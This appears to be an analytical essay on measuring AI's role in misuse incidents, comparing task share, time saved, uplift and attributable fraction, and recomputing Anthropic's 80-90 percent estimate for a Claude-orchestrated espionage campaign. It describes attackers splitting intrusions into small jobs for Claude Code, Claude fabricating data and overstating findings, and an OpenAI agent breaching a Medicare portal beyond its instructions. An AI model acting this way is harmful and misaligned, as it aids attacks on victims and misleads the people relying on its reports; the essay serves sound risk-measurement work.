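# Measuring how much of a real incident an AI system did, and how much difference it made

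## What it means to say that an AI did part of an attack

People use AI models to break into computer networks, run scams and do other harm, and the companies and researchers who study these cases often quantify the AI's role. Some of their figures measure how much of the work the AI did, and others measure how much it improved people's results. The two are easy to confuse, which matters because AI developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards once their models become dangerous enough, and they need a way to tell when that happens.

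Two published results show how much measures of an AI's share of the work can differ from measures of the difference it made. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state used its AI model, Claude, to target roughly thirty organisations. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, in which 153 novices with next to no laboratory training were assigned by chance to a group with AI or a group with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed a workflow that modelled the making of a virus, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

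These results do not conflict. Anthropic estimated what share of the tactical work Claude did. It had no comparison group of equal skill and funding attempting the same campaign without Claude, so its figure doesn't show whether the spies would otherwise have got into fewer networks, or into the same ones some weeks later. There is some reason to think they would have managed a good deal without Claude, since Anthropic called the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the tools Claude ran were overwhelmingly ordinary open-source ones. One reason to doubt this is that at its busiest Claude was carrying out several operations a second, which no human team can match.

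Hong and colleagues had a comparison group, so they could estimate what difference the AI made. Their result gives almost no information about the AI's share of the work. The models gave advice, and the participants handled all the cells and liquids themselves. The AI's share of the hands-on steps was zero by design, and would have been zero even if the group with AI had succeeded ten times as often.

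### Share, time and capability

Measures of an AI's part in an operation fall into three groups: the share of the tasks it did, the time it saved, and what the person could not have done without it.

An AI share is the fraction of an operation that the AI carries out, and it always needs a unit. Suppose a woman fills in her tax return using a calculator for every sum. The calculator's share is 100 percent if the unit is sums. It is tiny if the unit is hours, because she spent most of the evening looking for receipts, and zero if the unit is decisions, such as whether the spare room qualifies as an office. For cyberattacks, the natural choice is a task share, which counts tasks, steps or commands. Anthropic's "tactical work" seems to be roughly a task share, though the company gave no exact unit. Tactical work excludes decision points, where a human must approve or choose something before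 the operation continues. At those points, Claude's operators picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to break-in and decided what to steal.

Time saved is how much sooner the same result arrives, or how many fewer working hours it takes. If the sums would have taken the woman an hour on paper and took ten minutes on the calculator, she saved fifty minutes and filed the same return. An attacker can spend the saved hours on more victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single hacktivist who pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Given enough months, the hacktivist could perhaps have breached any one of the 14 unaided, but may not have been able to attempt all 42. At some number of targets, the time saved amounts to an ability the person did not have before.

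The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI. Uplift is how much better a person or group does with the AI than in the counterfactual. If a woman and her neighbour both use a calculator for every sum on their tax returns, its task share is the same for both. The woman can add, so the calculator gives her no uplift in whether she can file a correct return. Her neighbour never learned percentages and would have filed nothing without it, so it changed the outcome for him.

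A claim about uplift also needs a baseline, meaning the tools and skills that people are assumed to have without the AI. Someone who has a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't need a calculator. Hong and colleagues let their comparison group use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but blocked AI tools. Plenty of safety testing has no baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that companies employ red teams, testers who try to coax harmful output from a model, but the resulting reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. A red team can therefore establish that a model will produce something dangerous without establishing whether a web search would have turned up the same thing.

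A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline of everything people can already get, including rival AI models. The argument for using this measure is that a developer prevents little harm by withholding help that attackers can get free elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, each new model adds only a little risk beyond what the others already pose, no developer sees a reason to strengthen its safeguards, and the total risk still rises.

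Writers use "uplift" to mean different things. Vaccaro and colleagues mean the extra *ability* to cause harm that a user gains over conventional tools. Anthropic, in its 2026 account of misuse, means how much more harm people *caused* with AI than without. These differ because an attacker can gain ability and still fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further variants. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI, harmful or otherwise. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seldom uses the word and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. "Uplift" figures from different organisations may therefore measure very different things.

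### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. The safeguards include security against theft of the model, filters on what it will answer, and limits on who may use it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Developers revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was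 rewriting its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026. Anthropic has also loosened what it promises to do alone. It now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it reasons that the danger to society depends on all developers and that the least careful would set the pace if the others paused.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has used two levels. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In biology, the thresholds are defined largely in terms of uplift. OpenAI's High level, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic relevant background, compared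 with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

An old baseline makes a new model look more dangerous than a current baseline would, but using one is defensible. If each model were compared only with the previous year's baseline, every increase in danger might look small even as the total increase since 2021 became very large. Neither "meaningful" nor "significantly" is defined by a number, and many thresholds leave unclear whether the human in the comparison already has AI help, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also notes.

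A threshold has no effect until somebody can tell that a model has reached it, preferably before attackers can use the model. For example, in early August 2026, before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI ran internal evaluations and announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. A task share from an attacker's logs could not have started this process, because no outside attackers had used Astra yet.

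Some thresholds don't depend on how much an AI helps a person. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Testing what the AI does alone comes much closer to measuring that ability than testing uplift to a novice does.

The measure also has to yield a firm answer, which Anthropic has found difficult with a threshold for automated AI research. In a February update, Anthropic (2026) judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A developer in that position can add safeguards without waiting for certainty, as OpenAI did in August, or keep arguing about whether its model has crossed the threshold.

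### Who publishes the figures

The best-known figures for the share of an attack done by AI come from AI providers. They have telemetry, the record of requests and responses for their own models, which almost no one else can see. But they cannot see what the attacker does by hand or with a competitor's model. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only Claude usage, and in 2026 that it could not see influence operations once they go live. It also selects which cases to publish. It describes the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so an average over them would probably overstate what an ordinary criminal gets out of Claude.

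It is hard to say whether a provider would rather report a high or a low share, because a high share is embarrassing but also advertises the model. After describing the spying campaign, Anthropic argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Security critics were sceptical of the 80 to 90 percent claim, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The figure may well be right, but Anthropic did not publish the logs behind it, so outsiders cannot recompute it.

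Security firms study the same attacks from the victim's side. They examine compromised machines, malware and sometimes files that attackers have left exposed on their own servers. This evidence often shows what happened and how fast, but unless it includes the attacker's exchanges with a model, the firms have to infer the AI's part. Sometimes a security firm and an AI developer both report the same activity. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a method of theft and malware delivery that Anthropic also traced, through Claude, to a group it linked to Russian espionage. Firms that sell protection have a commercial reason to find AI-driven attacks alarming.

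Research groups can compare similar people with and without AI, which no incident report can do, but they study volunteers in an artificial setting. Their funders may also have an interest in the result. The funders of the laboratory trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A finding of no significant benefit from AI suits that industry. However, the funders had little room to bias the result, because they had no authority over the design, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

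Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests of models, including in simulated attacks, and may get access to a model before its release or with its safeguards off. They have no product to sell, but they generally depend on developers for that access, and they answer to governments that want to look both vigilant about AI and attractive to the companies that build it.

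All these measures assume that a person deliberately uses an AI to cause harm, whether through espionage, fraud or a weapon. But an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software with little supervision, can exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026) covers an example from June 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In such a case the AI may perform every action, making its task share 100 percent, even though people chose its goal, access and safeguards.

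## Why the measures give different answers for the same operation

Suppose an operation has ten steps. Nine take a skilled person two hours each and the tenth takes 22 hours, for a total of 40 hours. A skilled team does the long step itself and gives the nine short ones to an AI, which does them ten times faster.

The task share is the number of steps the AI did, divided by the number of steps in the operation:

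$$\text{task share} = \frac{9}{10} = 90\%$$

The time share, f, is the fraction of human working time that the AI took over. The nine short steps would have cost the team 18 of its 40 hours:

$$f = \frac{18}{40} = 45\%$$

The AI's share is twice as large in steps as in hours because it took the short steps. An investigator could also count hours from time-stamped logs, which gives a much lower figure. With the AI's help, the nine steps take 1.8 of the operation's 23.8 hours, or about 8 percent. This figure shrinks as the AI works faster, so it is a bad guide to how much work the AI took on. Counting the hours people would have needed avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate them.

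### Time saved

Let s be how many times faster the AI does its part. Of the original working time, the fraction 1 − f stays as it was and the fraction f shrinks to f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}}$$

With f = 0.45 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/0.595, or about 1.7, and the team saves 16.2 hours. A much faster AI would save little more time, because the long step would still take 22 hours. Even if the AI did its nine steps instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

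Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about the gain from adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, treating AI agents as the processors and work that needs fresh human thought as the part that more processors cannot speed up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about hardware design, gives an invented example with an even smaller gain. If an AI does a fifth of the work 20 times faster, the whole job gets done only 1.235 times faster.

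If the AI instead takes the 22-hour step and leaves the nine short ones to the team, its task share falls from 90 percent to 10 percent and its time share rises to 55 percent. The operation then takes 20.2 hours, a speed-up of almost 2, so the AI saves more time than it did by taking the nine short steps.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody has to check the AI's work, but either assumption can be wrong. If the team could work on the long step while the AI did the others, the operation would take 22 hours. If the team spent an hour checking each of the nine steps, the operation would take 32.8 hours, and the speed-up would drop to about 1.2. Studies that time people with and without AI don't need these assumptions, because the times they measure already reflect any checking and overlap.

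### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

The skilled team would have finished without the AI, so on a simple view the AI made no difference to whether it succeeded. Write p₀ for the chance of success without the AI and p₁ for the chance with it. Uplift can be the difference between them or the ratio:

$$\text{uplift (difference)} = p_1 - p_0 \qquad\qquad \text{uplift ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

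For the skilled team the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

A novice running the same operation might be able to attempt nine of the steps but almost always fail at one of the two-hour ones. If the AI does only that step, its task share is 10 percent. Because every step is necessary, the operation's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, assuming the earlier steps worked. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in its models of nine kinds of cyberattack.

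Suppose the novice has a 40 percent chance of getting through the other nine steps, and the AI raises the chance of passing the hard step from 1 percent to 50 percent. The chance of completing the operation then rises from 0.4 percent to 20 percent. The uplift is 19.6 percentage points if measured as a difference and a factor of 50 if measured as a ratio.

The uplift ratio would be 50 whatever the novice's chance of completing the other nine steps, because that chance cancels out. A large ratio can therefore mislead, because an AI that removes one obstacle but leaves another in place may cause very little harm. If the novice could complete the other nine steps only once in a thousand tries, the AI would raise the chance of completing the operation only from 0.001 percent to 0.05 percent.

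Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio. Their term for the ability to do harm that a model adds to conventional tools is *harmful capability uplift*, and they measure it as

$$U = \frac{HAI}{H}$$

where HAI is how well people perform with the AI and H is how well they perform without it. A U of 1 means that the AI adds nothing, and a U of 5 means that people do five times as well. When H is zero the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the highest level of scrutiny because the AI has enabled someone to do a thing they could not do at all.

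The ratio, U, appeals to its proponents partly because it has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks whether performance means accuracy, speed or a mark out of a hundred. These comparisons seem less reliable than that suggests. A written plan that scores 50 marks instead of 20 has a U of 2.5, but it may not be 2.5 times as likely to work. An infinite U, the flag for new capabilities, is also sensitive to luck in small studies. If one novice in twenty can do a task unaided, a comparison group of twenty has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no successes. U would then be infinite if even one person succeeded with the AI.

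Vaccaro and colleagues also want experiments to include a third condition, with the AI working alone. They divide HAI by the person's result or the AI's, whichever is higher, to see whether the two do better together than either does alone. Suppose people succeed 2 percent of the time, the AI alone 6 percent, and people with the AI also 6 percent. U is 3, but the people have added nothing to what the AI could do alone. A developer worried about an AI acting alone would want to know that, and couldn't learn it from U by itself.

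After a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift is "not well defined" and therefore hard to measure. They recommend starting from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker, the attacker's motives and the resources available. Uplift might mean completing a task with poor equipment if the attacker is working alone and has little skill, but the amount produced would be a better measure for an attacker who needs a certain quantity of something.

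The two papers are compatible. Dividing HAI by H is easy once someone has decided whose performance to measure, on what task and with what tools, but Romero-Severson and colleagues found that those decisions are unsettled.

### How many successes are due to the AI

Suppose that 2 percent of attempts succeed without AI and 6 percent succeed with it. Epidemiologists would call the ratio between these rates the relative risk, RR, which here is 3. From it they calculate the attributable fraction:

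$$\text{attributable fraction} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR} = \frac{3-1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

In a thousand attempts, 20 would succeed without AI and 60 succeed with it. The extra 40 make up two thirds of the 60.

The same figures can also make AI's effect look much smaller. Of the 980 attempts that would have failed without AI, 40, or about 4 percent, succeeded because of it. A newspaper could accurately report either that two thirds of the successful attacks depended on AI or that AI made no difference to 96 percent of attempts.

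The formulas give the results below for the ten-step operation. The novice's time share and speed-up are based on the hours a skilled person would need.

| Measure | Skilled team, AI does nine short steps | Novice, AI does one short step |
|---|---|---|
| Task share | 90% | 10% |
| Time share | 45% | 5% |
| Speed-up | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| Uplift (difference) | 0 | 19.6 points |
| Uplift ratio | 1 | 50 |
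| Attributable fraction | 0 | 98% |

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) sets out two assumptions needed to conclude that two thirds of the successes would not have happened without the AI. One is that the groups with and without AI are otherwise alike. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance differences. But real attackers choose whether to use AI, and if the more skilled ones are more likely to use it, some of the gap between 2 and 6 percent reflects their skill.

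The other assumption is that the AI never turns a success into a failure. Suppose its bad advice causes 10 of the 20 attacks that would have succeeded without it to fail. There are still 60 successes in total, so the AI must have made 50 of them possible, which is 83 percent. If it caused all 20 to fail, it would be responsible for all 60 successes. The share of successes that the AI made possible could therefore be anywhere from two thirds to 100 percent.

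An AI could plausibly hinder a capable attacker. Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate cybersecurity experts, who judged that the AI tools of 2025 would cause friction for top-level state spies and could mislead them. The resulting estimate was that AI *reduced* the expected harm from such espionage. This evidence is weak because the experts were simulated, and part of the reduction was an artefact of how they stated their uncertainty.

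A numerical example in Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, indicates how badly the formula can fail when an AI helps some people and hinders others. Suppose its numbers describe 100 novices and 100 experts. Without AI, 10 novices and 80 experts succeed. With AI, 40 novices and 10 experts succeed. Total successes fall from 90 to 50, so the attributable fraction is minus 80 percent, which is impossible for a share. Yet at least 30 of the 40 successful novices needed the AI, so at least 60 percent of the 50 successes would not have happened without it. A model like this would lower the total number of attacks but still give a dangerous ability to people who lacked it.

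Another version of the fraction covers a whole population, including people who were never exposed. If a thousand attackers use AI and a thousand do not, they have 80 successes between them. The AI accounts for 40 of these, so the fraction is a half instead of two thirds. Anyone quoting such a figure needs to say whether it covers all attacks or only those that used AI.

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that it is meaningless to describe the fraction as the share of cases somebody could prevent unless some intervention could remove the exposure and change nothing else. The same problem arises when a developer decides whether to restrict a model, because attackers who lose access to it can still use other models. Suppose they switch to a rival model with which 5 percent of attempts succeed. Withdrawing the first model then prevents 10 of the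 60 successes, or 17 percent, even though two thirds of the 60 depended on having some AI.

### From a group to a single case

If a successful attack is drawn at random from the group behind the figures, there is a two-thirds chance that the AI made the difference. But an investigator explaining a particular attack usually knows something about the attacker, which can change that probability completely.

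Suppose that the thousand attempts came from 20 experts, who always succeed, and 980 novices, who never succeed without AI. With AI, 40 of the novices succeed. The success rates are still 2 percent without AI and 6 percent with it, and the attributable fraction is still two thirds. But the probability that a successful attacker needed the AI is 1 for a novice and 0 for an expert. It is two thirds only if we don't know which kind of attacker it was.

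Courts have met this problem in claims about illness. If an exposure at least doubles the risk of a disease, the attributable fraction is at least half, and some courts take this as evidence that the exposure more likely than not caused a particular person's disease. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 case about breast implants, in which a federal court in California required proof of a doubled risk. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, accepts the inference only if nothing distinguishes the person from the group. It adds that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause, because the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the probability that it was.

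The fraction can also miss successes that the AI only brought forward. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen, which may cause asthma in someone who would have developed it later anyway. The usual formulas cannot account for such cases. According to Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause even if the harm would have come later without it, so treating the fraction as the probability of causation is a common fallacy.

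Whether the AI gave the skilled team any uplift depends on the time limit. The team finishes in 23.8 hours with AI and 40 without. Researchers who count successes after 30 hours will therefore attribute the team's success entirely to the AI, while those who count after 50 hours will find that the AI made no difference. If the defenders would have shut the team out at hour 35, the team got in only because the AI saved it time. The table's zero uplift for the skilled team holds only if there is no such deadline.

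### Where one step ends and the next begins

A more basic weakness of the task share is that it depends on how finely someone divides the same work. The skilled team's AI did nine steps out of ten, or 90 percent. An analyst who groups the nine short steps together as "preparation" will find that the AI did one task out of two, or 50 percent. An analyst who splits the 22-hour step into eleven two-hour steps will find that it did nine out of twenty, or 45 percent, which equals the time share because the steps are now equally long. Counting commands instead of steps could give 98 percent, if each short step takes 100 commands and the long one, which is mostly thinking, takes 20.

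There may be no natural way to divide an operation into tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into tasks, and then into jobs, by weighing the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination. On that view, the number of tasks in an operation depends partly on how the group has organised itself, so two gangs could use an AI for identical work and end up with different task shares.

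Counting commands gives an AI a larger share of the operation when it makes more mistakes, even though the measure looks more objective. An AI that needs three attempts at everything issues three times as many commands as one that gets things right the first time, so its share is larger. A person who thinks for a day and then types one line gets a tiny share because only the typed line is counted.

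A standard list of steps would at least make the figures comparable. Murray and colleagues build their models from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad tactics. But a share counted in tactics would still give a tactic that took a minute the same weight as one that took a month.

The attributable fraction has a similar weakness, because it depends on how broadly a researcher defines the exposure. Levine points out that treating an age over 15 as the risk factor for breast cancer could give an attributable fraction of 100 percent. Researchers could similarly inflate the share of all attacks attributable to AI by counting attackers as AI users if they had once asked a chatbot to fix an email. The fraction would rise as long as such attackers did even slightly better than those who used no AI.

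### Credit among necessary steps

The novice's success can't be straightforwardly divided into a percentage for the AI and a percentage for the person. The operation would almost certainly have failed without the AI, so by the counterfactual test nearly all of the success is due to the AI. But nobody would have done the other nine steps without the novice, so by the same test all of it is also due to the novice, and the two shares add up to almost 200 percent.

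Levine explains that in epidemiology, the attributable fractions for separate causes of a disease usually sum to more than 100 percent, because preventing any one of several necessary causes would have prevented the case. A heart attack may be attributable to high blood pressure and also to high cholesterol. She cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that it is meaningless to divide causation among interacting factors.

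Anyone who wants shares that add up to 100 percent has to adopt a convention. The best known is the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each contributor the average of what it adds on joining, across every order in which the contributors could have joined. If success needs both the novice and the AI, whichever joins second adds everything. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

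This is fair in a sense, but it has drawbacks. If nine different people do the other nine steps, there are ten necessary contributors, and the AI's credit drops from a half to a tenth, even though it did the same step and removing it would have had the same effect. The calculation also requires a success rate for every combination of contributors. Ten contributors have 1,024 combinations, and nobody will have tried most of them.

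Murray and colleagues note that Shapley values tend to give necessary factors too little credit. They avoid this by working with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, so each factor's credit depends only on how much that factor grew. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the success rate, harm grows sixfold. The attempts get log 2/log 6 of the credit, or 39 percent, and the success rate gets the other 61 percent. The method works well for dividing an increase in risk among its components, which is how Murray and colleagues use it. It fails when a component starts at zero, as when a person could not do the step at all before, because zero has no logarithm.

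A decision about safeguards probably doesn't require dividing the credit. A developer wants to know what would happen if attackers lost access to the model, and that question has an answer even when the shares of the credit add up to 200 percent.

### More attempts

Everything so far has concerned a fixed number of attempts, but an AI that makes attempts cheaper may lead to more of them. Murray and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uplift:

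$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{chance of success per attempt, with AI}}{\text{chance of success per attempt, without AI}}$$

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker, with AI}}{\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker, without AI}}$$

Suppose the skilled team has 2,000 working hours in a year and succeeds in half of its operations. Without the AI, each operation takes 40 hours, so the team can run 50 and succeed in 25. With the AI, each takes 23.8 hours, so it can run 84 and succeed in 42. The efficacy uplift is 1, because the AI hasn't improved the odds of any single operation. The volume uplift is about 1.7, the same as the speed-up, and the team does about 1.7 times as much harm. In general, people can use a gain in speed to do more instead of finishing early, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes as Gustafson's law, a counterpoint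 to Amdahl's law.

The attributable fraction changes with the unit here too. None of the team's success is attributable to the AI when measured per attempt, but 17 of its 42 successes, or 40 percent, are when measured per year. An experiment that gives each participant one attempt can only produce the per-attempt figure.

Some risk models assume that AI does not change the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as a difference in expected yearly harm, which depends on the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. This is more useful than a success rate because it measures harm. But the model holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out any harm from an AI that leads more people to try. The assumption may matter little for a rare and difficult crime. For phishing, where an attacker can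 send another message for almost nothing, it would miss much of the effect. Harm can grow even while the success rate falls. For example, five times as many attempts at half the success rate would produce two and a half times as many victims.

It is uncertain how far attackers would go in this direction. In Murray and colleagues' models, the largest volume uplifts were for phishing and data breaches, though the researchers warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts predicted that attackers would run short of infrastructure and that more attempts would increase their risk of being caught.

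## Shares reported for single attacks

The ten-step operation came with a list of its steps and the hours each one takes. Investigators of real attacks have no such list, so they count whatever the records contain. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the 2025 spying campaign from its own telemetry. A few months later Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, counted the commands in files that an intruder in Mexican government networks had left exposed on the internet. The two percentages measure different things, though they look alike.

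### The spying campaign

Anthropic calls the group behind the spying campaign GTG-1002. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers had built their own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An operator entered a target. The software then split the attack into small jobs, assigned them to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved on to the next phase, stopping occasionally for a human's approval.

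Anthropic reports Claude's share against more than one total. In its full account, it gives Claude 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and the humans 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", but in a shorter summary for the public, it gives Claude 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". The campaign includes choosing the targets and building the attack software, which people did and which hardly counts as tactical work. Anthropic also describes the humans' role as strategic, which leaves it unclear who did the rest of the tactical work.

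Anthropic says it based the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". At the busiest times, requests came faster than anyone can type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, and Anthropic concludes from this that Claude was sifting stolen files by itself, not explaining things to an operator. This is good evidence that Claude worked unattended for long stretches, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic published no unit, total or calculation.

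One of those inputs, the peak request rate, was wrong at first. The public summary gave it as thousands of requests per second, and a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". At three requests a second, sending three thousand takes about 17 minutes instead of about a second. Anthropic did not change its estimate of 80 to 90 percent, so the estimate probably never depended on the mistaken rate, but outsiders can't check that without the calculation.

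### Recomputing the figure

Anthropic's full account contains two worked examples that allow a rough recalculation. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness in a target's systems, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

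Claude's share of the time is lowest if its shortest time is paired with the operator's longest. In the first example, the lowest share is 60 minutes out of 70, or 86 percent, and the highest is 240 minutes out of 242, or 99 percent. The second example gives the same range, from 120 minutes out of 140 to 360 out of 365.

The true shares were probably nearer the middle, because a longer job usually leaves the operator more to review. Pairing short times with short and long with long gives 95 to 97 percent, which is more than Anthropic's own estimate. Human work outside these two examples could explain the gap. The longest times in the examples add up to ten hours for Claude and half an hour for the operator. If people spent another 37 minutes on other work, such as picking the target, Claude's share would fall to 90 percent, and another two hours would lower it to 80 percent.

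Counting steps gives a closer match. In the first example, Anthropic lists fourteen steps for Claude and two for the operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the attack, so Claude's task share is 14 out of 16, or 88 percent. The second example lists nine steps for Claude and two for the operator, which gives 82 percent. Both results fall inside Anthropic's range, but this may be a coincidence, since Anthropic cites tempo and volume and never mentions counting steps. As with the ten-step operation, a coarser division changes the result. Anthropic groups Claude's fourteen steps under five headings, and counting those five instead of the fourteen steps gives 5 out of 7, or 71 percent.

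Counting decision points gives Claude nothing at all. Anthropic's summary puts them at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign, and humans decided every one.

| Unit | Exploiting a weakness | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time, widest range | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Clock time, like paired with like | 96–97% | 95–96% |
| Steps listed by Anthropic | 88% | 82% |
| Decision points | 0% | 0% |

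The zeros are true by definition, and Claude made plenty of smaller choices, including which stolen passwords to try on which systems and which of the stolen data mattered. The humans' approvals may also have involved very little thought. *The Wall Street Journal* reported some of the operators' messages, and *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* repeats a few of them. One was "yes, continue", and another was "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" A count of decisions gives these two messages equal weight, even though only the second required knowing what a right answer would look like.

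### Why Claude's hours are not expert hours

The clock times, four hours for Claude and ten minutes for the human, don't measure effort. An hour of Claude's time can include a long wait for a scan to finish, which wouldn't count as expert work if a human did the waiting. Claude can also get through far more in an hour than a person can, especially when the job is reading, and several copies of it were running at once. Some of its hours are therefore equivalent to a few minutes of skilled human work and others to days. Anthropic doesn't specify how long skilled people would have needed, saying only that the work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time".

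The operators' minutes are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured them. It presumably used the time between Claude's report and the operator's next message, which would miss anything the operator did before the session or on another computer.

Claude's mistakes also make its share of the work harder to measure. Anthropic says Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its important discoveries were already public. If Claude invents ten passwords, writes them down, tries each one and files a report, this adds to the number of requests without getting the attackers any further.

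False findings also make work for people. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, but that is hard to reconcile with an operator spending two to ten minutes on up to four hours of output. The operators may have been less careful than Anthropic suggests, or they may have checked the results somewhere Anthropic could not see, in which case its estimate of the human share is too low.

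Software other than Claude also did some of the work. The attackers' own software moved the operation from phase to phase, and Claude used ordinary network scanners and password crackers. If Claude starts a scanner that probes a thousand addresses, an analyst can credit the probing to Claude, to the scanner or to the people who set up the operation. Hackers were automating scans long before language models existed, so at least some of what Claude did would have been automated anyway.

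### What the critics got right

Security specialists criticized Anthropic's account of the incident within days. Most of their objections concern something other than the 80 to 90 percent figure, though they are often grouped together as doubts about it.

According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, computer security expert Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces an attacker leaves, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, which security teams use to check whether the same attacker has been in their own networks. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted another specialist who found that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". Anthropic also did not name the victims or the tools, or explain how it had linked the attackers to China.

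This is a fair criticism of the evidence, and probably the most serious one. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that the attack happened as described. But even a full list of indicators would not have settled how much of it Claude did, because an internet address doesn't show whether a person or a model issued a command. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for another group that it believed was using language models. The Stack quotes Volexity's warning that "no single data point" can prove such use. Volexity had to infer it from the group's nonsensical decisions, its speed and the variety of its campaigns. To check the 80 to 90 percent figure, outsiders would need the session logs and Anthropic's counting rule. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked for the logs, according to PC Gamer.

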